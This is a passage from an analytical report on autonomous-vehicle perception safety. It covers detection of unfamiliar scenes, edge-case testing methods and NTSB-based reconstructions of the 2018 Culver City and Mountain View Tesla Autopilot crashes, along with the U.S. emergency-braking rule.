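4. They compute the same list for a new image. If it lies where the model has low density, they classify the image as unfamiliar.

A variant uses the distance to the 50th-nearest training image instead of the bell curves and gives similar results. Two existing networks, U3HS and Prior2Former, handle unknown objects by estimating the uncertainty of their prediction for each pixel.

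The table shows how well the bell-curve method distinguished other datasets from Cityscapes. The error rate is the share of one group (familiar or unfamiliar) that the detector gets wrong when its threshold is set to get 95 percent of the other group right. The ranking score is the chance that the detector scores a random unfamiliar image as less familiar than a random familiar one, so guessing would score 50 percent.

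| Unfamiliar images | Error rate | Ranking score |
|---|---|---|
| ACDC (fog, rain, snow and night) | 0.3% | 99.9% |
| A2D2 (a mild change of place) | 0.6% | 99.9% |
| Indian Driving Dataset | 0.8% | 99.8% |
| Rainy Cityscapes | 4.5% | 99.1% |
| Foggy Cityscapes | 64.1% | 84.5% |

The detector performs best on datasets with different cameras and streets, so it may partly be recognising the camera or the place. Foggy Cityscapes adds artificial fog to the original scenes, so fog is the only difference, and the detector performs poorly on this dataset.

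Schmidt and colleagues reply that the fog their detector misses is mostly harmless. In the lightest of three levels of fog, the detector's error rate was 84 percent, but Prior2Former still labelled the scene fairly well, scoring 76 out of 100. In the thickest fog, that score fell to 68, and the detector's error rate was only 7 percent. However, a score averaged over whole scenes can hide a missed obstacle. In their own test on Lost & Found, a dataset of obstacles lying on the road, the lightest fog raised U3HS's error rate in finding obstacles from 26 to 45 percent, while the fog detector's error rate on the same images was 92 percent.

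A learned detector of unfamiliar input has other blind spots. It relies on features that a network learned for another purpose, so it can't detect a change in a property that those features don't register. It also averages over the whole image, which makes small objects harder to detect. To imitate a faulty sensor, Schmidt and colleagues covered part of the image with a white patch, but they left patches smaller than 0.7 percent of the image out of the test because the detector could not find them reliably. A pedestrian 70 pixels tall and 25 wide covers less than 0.1 percent of a two-megapixel image. The separate search for unknown objects is meant to catch such cases, but apart from the Lost & Found dataset, they illustrate it only with example pictures of a frisbee and a bear. Both checks may miss a worker holding a stop sign, since every part of the scene is familiar.

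A network's own confidence is an even worse guide. When Schmidt and colleagues averaged U3HS's uncertainty over each image, the ranking score on the Indian streets was 9.5 percent, far below what guessing would score. The network's uncertainty was usually lower on the unfamiliar streets than on the familiar ones. This fits Koopman's warning that machine learning tends to be overconfident on edge cases. Such overconfidence is a serious problem for a robotaxi that has to detect on its own when it needs a remote assistant.

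### Known and unknown scenarios in ISO 21448

The international standard ISO 21448 deals with hazards that arise when a system works as its designers intended but the design is inadequate for the situation, as when a working camera and detector miss a pedestrian against a low sun. Hodge, Paterson and Alexander (2026) explain in *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* that the standard classifies scenarios by whether developers know of them and whether they are hazardous. The examples in this table are invented.

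| | Harmless | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | A pedestrian crosses in clear daylight | Tests have shown that the detector misses pedestrians against a low sun |
| Unknown | A carnival float that nobody planned for, which the car avoids | A combination nobody has considered, which the car mishandles |

For known hazards, developers must identify the triggering conditions, which are the circumstances that turn a design weakness into dangerous behaviour, and show by testing that the car now handles them. They must also search for unknown hazards using methods such as simulation and randomised scenarios. Nobody can show that no unknown hazards remain, so the goal is to show that the remaining risk is acceptably low.

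Once a hazardous scenario is found, a successful fix makes it harmless. On Koopman's network with 100,000 kinds of hazard, 99 percent would still be unknown after 10 million miles. A Good-Turing estimate can indicate how often the car will meet unknown scenarios, but not how many of them are hazardous. A software update can also make a harmless scenario hazardous again.

Koopman describes an encounter that shows how hard an unknown hazard can be to notice. He saw a person beside the road and a dog in the middle of it, and he slowed down because something felt risky. He then noticed that the dog was standing only on its hind legs and realized it was straining against a cable leash he could not see. If he had driven between them, he would have caught the leash and dragged the dog.

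### Collecting and creating rare scenes

The most direct remedy is to search recordings from cars that people drive themselves. Americans drive about three trillion miles a year, according to Liu and Feng. If a million customer cars each drove 10,000 miles in a year, they would cover 10 billion miles and encounter each of Koopman's 100,000 rare hazards about ten times. A fleet of that size would largely solve the problem of encountering these hazards, but the developer would still have to find them in the recordings.

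Tesla's approach, known as shadow mode, runs the driving software in the background and compares its decisions with the driver's. A disagreement may point to a scene worth keeping. But if neither the software nor the driver notices a hazard and nothing happens, the system has no disagreement to record. It can also produce too many false flags. In the example, one every 100 miles would add up to 100 million a year, compared with a million real hazards. Liu and Feng remarked in 2024 that the published literature contained no details of Tesla's method, so outsiders cannot judge how many rare hazards it finds. Retraining on the collected scenes may also fail to fix the fault, as happened with Waymo's cars and stopped school buses.

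Engineers can also stage rare scenes on a test track. Mcity reports that at the University of Michigan's test site, a real car drove among virtual cars that Feng and colleagues had trained to manoeuvre dangerously. The University of Michigan (2023) reported that this made testing thousands of times faster. But a camera can't see a virtual car, so the method is better suited to testing a car's decisions than its perception.

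Koopman objects that track tests and simulation cover only situations that somebody has thought of. Reusing a fixed set of tests adds another problem, which Koopman, Kane and Black (2019) call the pesticide paradox. Developers who fix bugs until the software passes every test have removed the bugs that those tests can find. Bugs that appear in slightly different situations may remain, much as insects resistant to a pesticide survive spraying.

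Synthetic images work best when developers already know what is missing from the training data. Koopman's team found that an early perception system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training data contained no rain or construction zones. Once developers know about such a gap, they can generate as many images of people in yellow clothing as they need. Newer generators, called world models, learn from recordings to predict how a traffic scene will develop, and can produce scenes that no one recorded. Zeng and Dong (2026), in *Latent World Models for Automated Driving*, warn that long generated sequences drift away from reality, and that more realistic images do not necessarily lead to safer driving. Koopman expects generated data to help with unusual combinations of familiar things, but not to be sufficient, because generators are themselves statistical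 models of existing data.

Language models can suggest scenarios that engineers have not considered. Hodge and colleagues built a system that runs in a loop on a laptop. One language model proposes a layout of obstacles based on the machine's requirements and surroundings, and a second criticises it. A simulator runs the improved version and measures how well the machine performs. The first model then varies the layouts that caused problems or proposes new ones. They report that the system found more edge cases and hazards than the simpler methods they compared it with. Their scenarios are arrangements of obstacles for a machine to steer around, so they don't test whether a camera recognises an unusual object.

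### Testing the riskiest scenes first

Companies can't examine every recording in detail. In *Do Not Forget the Obvious RISC*, Hüger (2026), who works for the automotive software company Cariad, proposes choosing which ones to examine by risk. He asked a language model for conditions in which a car might miss pedestrians and cut the list to six: low light, pedestrians close to vehicles (who may be partly hidden), small or distant pedestrians, motion blur, glare and crowds. The frames that share a condition form a slice. Each slice has a weight that reflects how serious a miss would be, how common the condition is, how hard detection is, and how likely people are to trust the system too much. A frame's risk score is the sum of the weights of its slices.

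Hüger scored 1,000 frames from a front camera and selected the 200 with the highest scores. Of these, 98.5 percent belonged to at least one slice and contained at least one pedestrian that a small standard detector missed, compared with 34.0 percent of frames selected at random and 35.0 percent of frames selected by a simple hand-written rule.

The comparison makes the method look better than it is. Of the 1,000 frames, 634 belonged to no slice and could not count as failures, whatever the detector missed. A random selection could therefore score at most about 37 percent on average, and it came close to that limit. The detector evidently missed someone in more than 90 percent of the frames that belonged to a slice, so picking any 200 of those would have worked almost as well as using the weights. Failures were also easy to find because the detector was very weak, missing 95.5 percent of the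 pedestrians in the random selection.

Another weakness in the scoring is that the slices for hidden, distant and crowded pedestrians rely on a detector's output. If the detector completely misses a lone pedestrian in a sharp, well-lit frame, the frame scores zero and goes to the bottom of the list, even though safety engineers would most want to see this kind of frame. Only two of the 1,000 frames fell in the low-light slice and three in the glare slice, so the study provides almost no evidence about either condition. Hüger acknowledges most of these limits. The most useful part of his proposal is probably the rule that testers should publish, next to each result, a list of the dangerous conditions for which they had too few examples.

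### Generalising to unseen scenes

Koopman assumes that a car learns nothing about one kind of hazard from meeting another. Optimists about large neural networks reject this assumption. A moderate ability to generalise would make the heavy tail manageable. If, for example, the 100,000 kinds fell into 2,000 families of 50, and one example were enough to learn a whole family, the car would meet each family once every 20 million miles. After 10 million miles it would have learned 39 percent of the families, compared with 1 percent of the kinds without generalisation. After 100 million miles it would have learned over 99 percent of the families, compared with less than 10 percent of the kinds.

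People can handle driving situations they have never met before. Liu and Feng note that human drivers typically learn in less than a hundred hours, and they consider models trained on large amounts of text and images a promising way to give cars similar abilities. Zeng and Dong survey many driving systems that use such models, including Alpamayo-R1, which reasons about cause and effect before it chooses a path.

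Tests by Schmidt and colleagues in 2025 offer some evidence that the choice of network can matter as much as the missing data. Prior2Former had no fog in its training data, yet its error rate in finding obstacles on the road stayed between 15 and 18 percent at every level of fog. The same fog badly impaired U3HS. Fog is only one kind of change, though, and the fog in this test was artificial.

The 2026 studies suggest that language models already contain considerable information about unusual hazards. In Hüger's study, one produced the relevant conditions when prompted. Koopman's statement that machine learning "has no common sense" is therefore too sweeping. But listing hazards for an engineer does not show that a model can recognise one from a moving car within a second or two.

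Waymo's crash record is indirect evidence for the optimists. In 271 million miles, its cars must have met a great many scenes that were not in their training data, and very few of those scenes ended in an injury. But remote staff help the cars, and Koopman considers such staff indispensable to today's robotaxis, so the record does not show how well the networks would do alone.

Zeng and Dong include among the field's unsolved problems failure to generalise from one environment to another and hallucination, in which a model produces things that are not there. They also caution that a model can predict recorded drives accurately and still drive badly, because its actions on the road change the input it receives next.

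A more direct test would be to remove whole categories of hazards from the training data, such as every scene with an animal, and measure how the car handles them. This is difficult with large models trained on internet images. Developers rarely know everything those images contain, so a scene missing from the driving data may not be new to the model.

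## The Culver City crash of January 2018: a stationary fire truck

On 22 January 2018, a Tesla Model S with Autopilot switched on drove into the back of a fire truck standing diagonally across a lane of Interstate 405 in Culver City, near Los Angeles. Nobody was hurt. A fire truck in that position looks like a scene that training data would lack. Gray (2018), in *Tesla Model S on ‘Autopilot’ Crashes into Fire Engine*, reported a day later that firefighters had put the car's speed at 65 mph, and the driver also believed he had been going about that fast. Data from the car showed about 31 mph. The lower speed makes the failure more puzzling, because a car travelling at 31 mph can stop in a short distance.

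### The last fifteen seconds

The truck had come to help after a collision on the other side of the motorway. It stood in the carpool lane with a police car behind it on the shoulder, both with their lights flashing. NTSB's *Rear-End Collision Between a Car Operating with Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2019) reconstructs the crash from data that Tesla downloaded from the car and gave to investigators.

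Autopilot had two main functions. Autosteer kept the car in its lane, and traffic-aware cruise control held a speed chosen by the driver, or a chosen time gap behind a slower vehicle. About five minutes before the crash, the driver set the speed to 80 mph on a road with a limit of 65, but heavy traffic kept the car far below the set speed.

| Time before impact | Tesla's speed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
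| 15 to 8 seconds | 9 rising to 18 mph | The Tesla followed a vehicle 9 to 14 metres ahead |
| 7 to 4 seconds | 21 mph | It followed a large SUV or pickup, and the gap shrank from 45 to 33 metres |
| 4 to 3 seconds | 21 mph | The SUV or pickup moved into the lane to the right |
| 3 seconds to impact | 21 rising to 31 mph | With no vehicle to follow, the Tesla accelerated towards 80 mph |
| 0.49 seconds | about 30 mph | The system detected a stationary object and warned the driver |
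| Impact | 30.9 mph | Neither the driver nor AEB had braked |

The SUV or pickup must have slowed to about 12 mph before it pulled out, because the gap between it and the Tesla shrank by 12 metres in three seconds. Its driver had presumably seen the fire truck. The Tesla's driver told investigators that he never saw it. He had a coffee and a bagel with him, and a witness in a neighbouring car thought he was looking down at a phone or another device. His phone records show no calls or texts around the time of the crash, but they do not cover other uses of the phone.

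### How much room there was to brake

If the Tesla accelerated evenly from 21 to 30.9 mph in the three seconds after the lane ahead cleared, it averaged 11.6 metres per second and covered about 35 metres. Braking at 7 m/s² from 21 mph (9.4 m/s) would have stopped it in 9.4² ÷ (2 × 7), or about 6 metres. According to NTSB's *Factual Report of Investigation* (2019), the cruise control could brake at up to half the acceleration of gravity. Even that gentler braking would have stopped the car in 9 metres.

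An attentive driver would also have had time to stop. If he had taken 1.5 seconds to react while the car kept accelerating, he would have needed about 25 of the 35 metres.

When the system detected the truck, the car was about 6.6 metres away and travelling at roughly 30 mph (13.4 m/s). Full braking from that moment would have reduced the impact speed to

√(13.4² − 2 × 7 × 6.6) ≈ 9.3 m/s

or about 21 mph, with less than half the energy of the actual collision. To avoid the truck altogether, full braking had to begin about 0.9 seconds before the moment of impact, only four-tenths of a second earlier than the detection.

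The car's acceleration did as much harm as the missing emergency braking. If the cruise control had held 21 mph for a few seconds after the SUV or pickup left the lane, the car would also have hit the truck at 21 mph, even without detecting anything. If it had held that speed and then braked fully at the same 6.6 metres, it would have stopped just short of the truck. A rule against accelerating into a stretch of road that has just come into view needs no machine learning, though it would make the car slightly sluggish.

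These figures assume even acceleration, a dry and level road, and brakes that reach full force immediately. If the brakes take 0.2 seconds to respond, the impact speed after late emergency braking rises from 21 mph to about 25 mph. The figures also assume that the lane cleared three seconds before impact, the low end of the NTSB's range. If it cleared four seconds before impact, the car had another 9 metres in which to brake.

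### Why a large, lit truck was hard to detect

Stationary objects straight ahead of a moving car all approach it at the same speed, so the fire truck had about the same Doppler shift as an overhead sign or a bridge, and the radar's resolution was too coarse to separate them well. Autonomous Vehicle Engineering (2021), a trade magazine, explains that cruise control systems typically ignore radar returns from objects that appear to be stationary, because on highways most of these are signs and overpasses. A car that responded to all of them would often brake unnecessarily.

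Tesla had tried to get around this problem 16 months before the crash. Tesla's *Upgrading Autopilot* (2016) announced that radar could now serve as a primary sensor without the camera having to confirm what it detected. But the concave bottom of a drinks can may look like a large, dangerous object to radar, as Fortune (2016) reported. An overhead sign beyond a rise in the road often seems to be on a collision course, and by the time the slope changes it is too late to brake. CleanTechnica's *Tesla Autopilot Upgrade Will Make Radar A Primary Control Sensor* (2016) describes Tesla's remedy. Customers' cars would record where radar detected stationary objects and compare when the software would have braked with what the driver did. Once several cars had passed an object safely, Tesla would list it as harmless. A truck that had arrived minutes earlier would not be on that list, so a radar working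 this way should have treated it as a hazard.

Tesla's description of AEB to the NTSB is hard to reconcile with that announcement. The crash car's AEB braked only if the radar and camera agreed, and Tesla said that complex or unusual vehicle shapes could delay or prevent the system from classifying a vehicle as a threat. Perhaps the 2016 change applied to other functions, or Tesla had altered the design by the end of 2017.

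The table uses invented figures to show what an agreement rule does. It assumes that the two sensors make their errors independently.

| When the car brakes | Hazards missed (of 1,000) | False alarms (in 100,000 clear scenes) |
|---|---|---|
| Radar alone detects a hazard | 50 | 500 |
| Camera alone detects a hazard | 80 | 200 |
| Both detect it | 126 | 1 |
| Either detects it | 4 | 699 |

With the agreement rule, the car brakes for a real hazard only if both the radar (95 percent) and the camera (92 percent) detect it, which happens 87.4 percent of the time if their detections are independent. False alarms almost disappear, but even without independence, a system that needs both sensors misses at least as many hazards as the worse of the two. It also can't brake until the slower sensor detects the hazard, which matters a great deal when half a second decides the outcome.

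Designers had good reason to worry about false alarms. More than 80 Nissan Rogue drivers complained to regulators that the car's emergency braking had activated unintentionally, according to Carrier Management, and ten of them said the road ahead had been clear. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS, 2018) drove a Tesla Model 3 for 180 miles and recorded 12 mild but unexpected slowdowns, seven of them at tree shadows. Designers can accept more missed hazards in exchange for fewer false alarms if they count on the driver to notice those hazards, but the driver at Culver City was not watching the road.

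The SUV or pickup also hid the fire truck until shortly before the crash. Engineers call this a cut-out scenario, in which the vehicle ahead changes lanes and reveals a stationary one. The software then has to detect the new object, work out that it is standing in the car's own lane, and decide to brake. These steps explain some of the delay, but probably not all of it. About two and a half seconds passed between the lane clearing and the detection, enough for a camera that takes ten frames a second to capture about 25 images of the truck.

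How much the radar filtering contributed is also uncertain. The NTSB brief calls stationary objects a challenge for manufacturers of such systems generally, but does not find that this car's radar discarded the truck.

### Whether the data lacked this case

The investigators did not have the camera data, so nobody can tell whether the neural network failed to detect the truck, detected something but could not classify it, or recognised the truck while the system waited for radar confirmation. More training images of fire trucks would help with the first two failures, but not with the third.

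IIHS ran track tests in 2018 that help narrow this down, although neither of its two Teslas was identical to the crash car. In one test, a vehicle ahead changed lanes and revealed an inflatable dummy car when the test car was about 4.3 seconds from hitting it. Both Teslas, with cruise control on, braked early and gently. The Culver City car had a similar amount of time, since at a steady 21 mph it would have reached the truck between 3.7 and 4.7 seconds after the lane cleared. So a Tesla's cruise control could handle this kind of manoeuvre when the revealed object was shaped like an ordinary car. The truck's unusual shape and angle may have made the difference, which gives some support to the missing-data reading.

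IIHS tested automatic emergency braking (AEB) alone by switching cruise control off and driving five cars at 31 mph towards a stationary dummy. Only the two Teslas hit it, although IIHS had rated the AEB systems of all five cars "superior". The test involved no fire truck and no cut-out, and the target was plain and fully visible. Tesla's AEB could therefore have failed at Culver City even if the scene had not been rare.

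A stopped vehicle is also one of the most common hazards on the road. Rear-end collisions, in which a car hits a vehicle ahead that is stopped, slower or braking, made up nearly a third of all American crashes in 2019. This figure comes from *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, a 2024 rule from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety and oversees recalls.

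Tesla also knew about the problem. The owner's manual warned that the cruise control "may not brake/decelerate for stationary vehicles", especially above 50 mph and when a vehicle the car is following moves out of the way to reveal one. The Culver City crash fit this description except for the speed. In ISO 21448 terms, it was a known hazardous scenario. Tesla left drivers to handle it and warned them in the manual, but this driver told investigators he had not read the manual.

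*Super Cruise for everyone* (2018) reports that a Model S on Autopilot hit another fire truck at 60 mph near Salt Lake City in May 2018, but adds that competing systems behaved similarly. All the cars in the IIHS tests came with similar warnings about stopped vehicles. On public roads, every model except the Tesla Model 3 failed at least once to respond to a stopped vehicle. A Mercedes E-Class travelling at 55 mph briefly detected a pickup stopped at a traffic light, then lost it and continued at speed until the engineer braked.

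The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the driver's failure to respond, due to inattention and overreliance on the system, together with an Autopilot design that let him disengage from driving and his use of it in ways that went against Tesla's guidance. It did not list the late detection as a cause. At Level 2 the driver is supposed to catch whatever perception misses, so a miss alone does not explain the crash. The car had detected no hands on the wheel in the 3 minutes and 41 seconds before the crash. Checking for hands on the wheel is a weak form of driver monitoring, and it was also an issue in the Mountain View crash two months later.

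The evidence that a lack of training data contributed to the crash is therefore weak. It may explain why the cruise control did not respond to this truck, but only the lost camera data could have settled that. With more training data, the system might have detected the truck a few tenths of a second earlier, which would have been enough to matter. A cautious delay before accelerating, or an AEB system that acted on one sensor when the evidence was strong, would have offered protection even if nobody had foreseen a diagonal fire truck, though the AEB system would have helped only if one of the sensors had detected the truck in time.

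### Stopped vehicles in later tests

Euro NCAP, the European programme that rates the safety of new cars, tested the driver assistance of ten models in 2018. Its *2018 Automated Driving Tests* (2018) noted that algorithms had difficulty identifying stationary objects, and that the hardest tests were the cut-out and the cut-in, in which another car suddenly moves into the lane. No car avoided a crash in these two tests without the driver's help, according to CarAdvice's *Testing highlights ‘significant confusion’ around self-driving cars*. Yet all five cars in the IIHS cut-out test had stopped in time, and both programmes tested the Tesla Model S. Euro NCAP's tests were most likely harder, perhaps because they left less time to react. The result of a cut-out test is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the speed and the time to collision.

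Results have since improved a great deal. Euro NCAP's *Assisted Driving 2020* (2020) gave the Tesla Model 3 full marks, 40 out of 40, for adaptive cruise control in a set of tests that included a stationary car and a cut-out. Euro NCAP's *Assisted Driving 2025* (2025) gave the Model S the same score. Euro NCAP's *Kia, Porsche, Renault, and Toyota raise the standard for Assisted Driving systems* reports that, despite this score, the Model S was graded only "Moderate" overall.

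These scores show that such systems can now handle a suddenly revealed car. They are weaker evidence about a fire truck at an angle, since engineers know the test scenarios in advance and can tune the software to them. IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) describes an AEB test, introduced in 2024, that adds a motorcycle and a semitrailer to the car as targets and uses higher speeds than the original test.

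In preliminary tests of model year 2025 cars, AEB systems still had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light, according to NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* (24 November 2026).

### The American rule on emergency braking

Nearly all new cars in the United States have AEB, mainly because 20 manufacturers promised in 2016 to install it. They met the pledge's last target in 2026, but the required performance is low. According to IIHS, the system only has to slow the car by 10 mph in one of two tests, run at 12 and 25 mph, or by 5 mph in both. A car travelling at 25 mph could therefore meet the requirement and still hit a stopped vehicle at 15 mph.

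The 2024 rule is much stricter. Automatic emergency braking (AEB) must work at up to 90 mph when there is a vehicle ahead, and in the official tests the car may not touch that vehicle at speeds of up to 62 mph. In the 2023 proposal, most of which NHTSA adopted, the top speed was 50 mph for tests in which the driver does not brake. By contrast, *Collision Avoidance Assist* in Tesla's current Model S manual still describes AEB as reducing the severity of a collision considered unavoidable.

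A car at 62 mph needs about 55 metres to stop at 7 m/s². To pass the hardest tests, its software must recognise a stopped vehicle at roughly that distance. Signs and bridges are also harder to tell apart from vehicles at that range, so the rule includes tests for false activation. NHTSA expected most cars to need only new software and about 5 percent to need a radar as a second sensor. It estimated that the rule would cost 354 million dollars and save at least 362 lives each year.

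Carmakers consider the no-contact requirement unrealistic. *NHTSA Agrees to Industry Request to Delay New Car Rating Updates* (Claims Journal, 2025) reports that their trade association, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, asked a court to overturn the rule and President Trump to reconsider it. In November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the deadline for large manufacturers from September 2029 to September 2031 because, it said, the technology had progressed less than expected. It also asked for data on false braking and the risks of unexpected braking. *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) quotes the campaign group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, which called the delay unnecessary and found it odd that the government was also speeding up the deployment of driverless cars that depend on automatic braking.

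The court case is on hold (Nelson Mullins, *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*), and the 2029 deadline stands unless NHTSA adopts its proposal.

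## The Mountain View crash of March 2018: a misread lane line

On 23 March 2018, two months after the Culver City crash, a Tesla Model X using Autopilot left its lane on US Highway 101 in Mountain View, California, and hit a crash barrier at about 71 mph. The driver, Walter Huang, a 38-year-old Apple engineer, died of his injuries. Unlike at Culver City, Autopilot had steered the car towards the obstacle.

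### The last eight seconds

The highway has six southbound lanes at this point. The far-left lane exits to State Route 85, and Huang was in the lane next to it, which continues along Highway 101. Where the two lanes separate, white lines enclose a triangle of pavement called a gore area, not meant for driving. The gore area widens until it reaches a concrete barrier, as NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* describes.

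The table combines data from NTSB slides (2022) with the account of the car's log in *Tesla crash* (Wagman, 2020). Wagman took that account from the investigators' findings.

| Time before impact | Distance to the barrier | Speed | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.9 seconds | 228 m | 64.3 mph | The Tesla followed a vehicle about 26 metres ahead |
| 5.9 seconds | 171 m | 64.1 mph | Autosteer steered left, and the car detected no hands on the wheel |
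| About 5 seconds | | | The software lost the lane lines and began to follow lines leading into the gore area |
| 3.9 seconds | 114 m | 61.9 mph | The car no longer detected a vehicle ahead and began to accelerate towards its set speed of 75 mph |
| About 3.5 seconds | | | The software found a right-hand line again, with the car near the middle of the gore area |
| Impact | 0 m | 70.8 mph | Neither Huang nor the car had braked |

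### How a gore area can pass for a lane

Autosteer keeps a car midway between the lane lines it detects. At the tip of the gore area, the line to the left of Huang's lane splits into two branches. The right branch continues beside his lane and the left branch follows the exit lane, with the gore area between them. If the right branch has worn away and the left one is still bright, the software may treat the left branch as the edge of Huang's lane. Where the gore area is two metres wide, this puts the midpoint one metre too far left, and the error grows as the gore area widens.

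The markings at Mountain View fit this explanation. A blog post, *NTSB report on Tesla Autopilot Silicon Valley Fatality is out*, points out that the most important worn line becomes the right side of the gore area and was already fading in Google's images from 2016. The NTSB's slides also list a failure to recognise the poor markings on that side. NTSB staff could not establish exactly why the car steered left. According to Wagman, they thought the likely cause was a combination of faded lines, bright sunshine and the vehicle ahead, which may have hidden some of the markings.

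Once the car was inside the gore area, the error was hard to detect from the lines alone. The car had a white line on each side, and the software classed the right-hand one as high-confidence. A check of the car's position against these lines would have shown it well centred. The path of the vehicle ahead might have revealed the mistake, because that vehicle stayed on the highway while the Tesla moved left. But when the cruise control no longer detected a vehicle ahead, it treated the road as clear.

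Worn paint and motorway exits are both common, so this was hardly a rare scene, but it may still have been a gap in the training data. After the crash, Tesla introduced a new vision system designed to recognise faded lane markings better, which suggests that the old one recognised them poorly. The improvement could have come from more training examples or from a change in the network's design.

The same car had made a similar error before. On 27 February, according to log data reported in Wagman (2020), *Why did a Tesla veer left before a fatal crash?*, Autosteer turned the wheel 6 degrees towards the same gore area. The wheel turned back two seconds later, with Huang's hands on it. His family said this had happened so often that he told both his wife and his brother. Each correction by a driver is the kind of disagreement that Tesla's shadow mode is designed to detect. If Tesla had collected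 and examined these corrections, its engineers could have found the problem before the crash.

### Why nothing stopped the car

The car had plenty of room to stop. Braking at 7 m/s² from 61.9 mph (27.7 m/s) takes 27.7² ÷ (2 × 7), or about 55 metres, and the car had 114 metres left when it began to accelerate. Even with the acceleration, full braking would have prevented the crash if it had begun 2.1 seconds before impact.

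The car's collision warning and AEB did not respond. The Nation Thailand's *Deadly Tesla crash tied to technology and human failures, NTSB says* (2020) reports the NTSB's finding that Tesla had not designed them to detect a crash barrier. Other manufacturers' systems had similar limits. NHTSA's *Automatic vehicle control systems* (2017) cites a 2011 research project in which no emergency braking system responded reliably to poles, trees or crossing vehicles. The researchers thought braking for such objects might cause too many false activations. Barriers could pose the same problem, because they line most motorways and lie straight ahead of the car on a bend.

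The acceleration did less harm than it did at Culver City. It raised the energy of the impact by about 31 percent, but at a steady 61.9 mph the car would have reached the barrier only a quarter of a second later. A rule against accelerating into newly revealed space would not have saved Huang unless the car had also braked or corrected its steering.

The last safeguard was a crash attenuator, a steel cushion at the end of the barrier that collapses to slow a car gradually. Eleven days before Huang's crash, a Toyota Prius had hit it at more than 75 mph, and its driver survived with a broken finger and a small tear in the lining of the aorta. NTSB's *Addressing Systemic Problems Related to the Timely Repair of Traffic Safety Hardware* (2019) found that the highway police had not reported the damage. State maintenance workers discovered it on 20 March and put out cones and a barricade, but they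 did not replace the attenuator until three days after Huang's crash. The NTSB concluded that Huang would probably have survived if the attenuator had been working.

Vehicles had hit this attenuator at least five times in the three years before Huang's crash, and another hit it two months afterward. Human drivers evidently made mistakes there too, though speeding or drinking can also send a car into a gore area. Even without knowing how Autopilot worked, people could have taken this crash history as a warning about the location.

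### Driveable-space braking

Later in 2018, Tesla added a safeguard that does not need to identify an obstacle. Its software estimates from camera images where the open road ahead ends. If the car gets too close to that boundary, a chime sounds and the car brakes as hard as it can. According to Wagman, the warning comes up to 2.5 seconds before a collision, and drivers cannot turn the function off while Autopilot is running. Unlike the Culver City car's AEB, the safeguard does not wait for radar to confirm what the camera detects.

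The table shows what braking at 7 m/s² could have done at Mountain View, assuming the car accelerated evenly until the brakes came on.

| Full braking begins | Speed at impact | Energy compared with the actual crash |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 seconds before | None (stops about 15 metres short) | 0% |
| 1.5 seconds before | 36 mph | 26% |
| 1 second before | 50 mph | 50% |
| 0.5 seconds before | 61 mph | 75% |

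With the longest warning Tesla describes, the car would have stopped before the barrier. With one second less warning, it would still have hit the barrier, but with about a quarter of the energy. These warning times are counted back from the actual impact, which braking would have delayed. Tesla says the function is mainly meant to warn the driver and make crashes less severe, not to prevent every crash at motorway speed. It also covers only "certain unknown objects".

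Driveable-space braking relies on the car's vision system, and therefore presumably on a neural network, so it is not a non-learned fallback. It also uses the same cameras as Autosteer. If bright sunshine contributed to the lane error at Mountain View, it could have impaired the braking function at the same moment, which would be a common-cause failure. NHTSA is now investigating how Tesla's camera-based software performs in reduced visibility.

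### The driver as the fallback

Because Autopilot is a Level 2 system, Huang was supposed to correct its errors. The NTSB concluded that a game on his phone had probably distracted him. ABC7 News' *Tesla's Autopilot feature questioned in deadly South Bay crash, NTSB report says* reports that the phone's records showed the game was active and in the foreground during his commute, but investigators could not determine how absorbed he was in it. The NTSB also based its conclusion on his failure to brake or steer.

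Tesla judged a driver's attention by torque, the small twisting force that hands exert on the steering wheel. Autopilot had been on for almost 19 minutes before the crash, and the car detected no torque for 34.4 percent of that time. The car gave two visual alerts and one audible alert, all more than 15 minutes before the crash, according to ISHN, a workplace safety magazine. In the last minute, it detected Huang's hands on the wheel for 34 seconds, but not during the final six seconds.

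Steering-wheel torque is a poor measure of attention because drivers need their eyes more than their hands to notice a hazard. A driver looking at a phone can keep a hand on the wheel, while one watching the road may hold it too lightly for the sensor to register. Sumwalt told the Senate that this makes the measure misleading. In 2017 the NTSB had asked six manufacturers to find better ways of monitoring drivers. Five described what they were doing, and Tesla did not officially respond.

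The alerts were also slow. In the version NHTSA described in 2017, the car started to slow down 30 seconds after the first visual alert if the driver ignored every warning. At 64 mph, a car travels about 860 metres in that time. After Mountain View, Tesla shortened the delay before the first alert to 10 seconds at 90 mph and 60 seconds at 25 mph. Both delays are still too long for an error that lasts six seconds.

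Another of Tesla's changes would have been more useful to Huang. The software now warns a driver sooner if it detects no hands on the wheel and has lost track of the lane lines. In Huang's car, it lost track of them about five seconds before impact. If an alert had sounded then and Huang had taken 1.5 seconds to react, he would have had about 3.5 seconds left, and he needed only 2.1 to stop. Even an alert 3.9 seconds before impact, when the car stopped detecting a vehicle ahead, would have left him just enough time.

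Huang relied on Autopilot at a place where he knew it made mistakes. A driver who has corrected an error many times can still miss it the next time. Suppose a car steers wrongly on 50 commutes a year, and the driver fails to notice one time in 100. The chance of catching all 50 errors is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61 percent. Huang's earlier corrections may also have convinced him that he could handle the problem.

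### Tesla's position and the NTSB's reply

Tesla said in 2018 that the crash could have happened only because Huang was not paying attention. It stressed that he had told his family Autopilot was unreliable at that location and had used it there anyway. An attentive driver could have prevented the crash with a small movement of the wheel, like the one Huang had made in February.

The NTSB agreed that distraction and overreliance were part of the probable cause, but it also included Autopilot's steering into the gore area "due to system limitations", whereas it had not listed the perception failure as a cause at Culver City. It added that Tesla's ineffective monitoring had made it easier for Huang to be inattentive. Bruce Landsberg, the board's vice chairman, argued that if a system has known bugs, "it's probably pretty foreseeable that somebody's going to have a problem with it".

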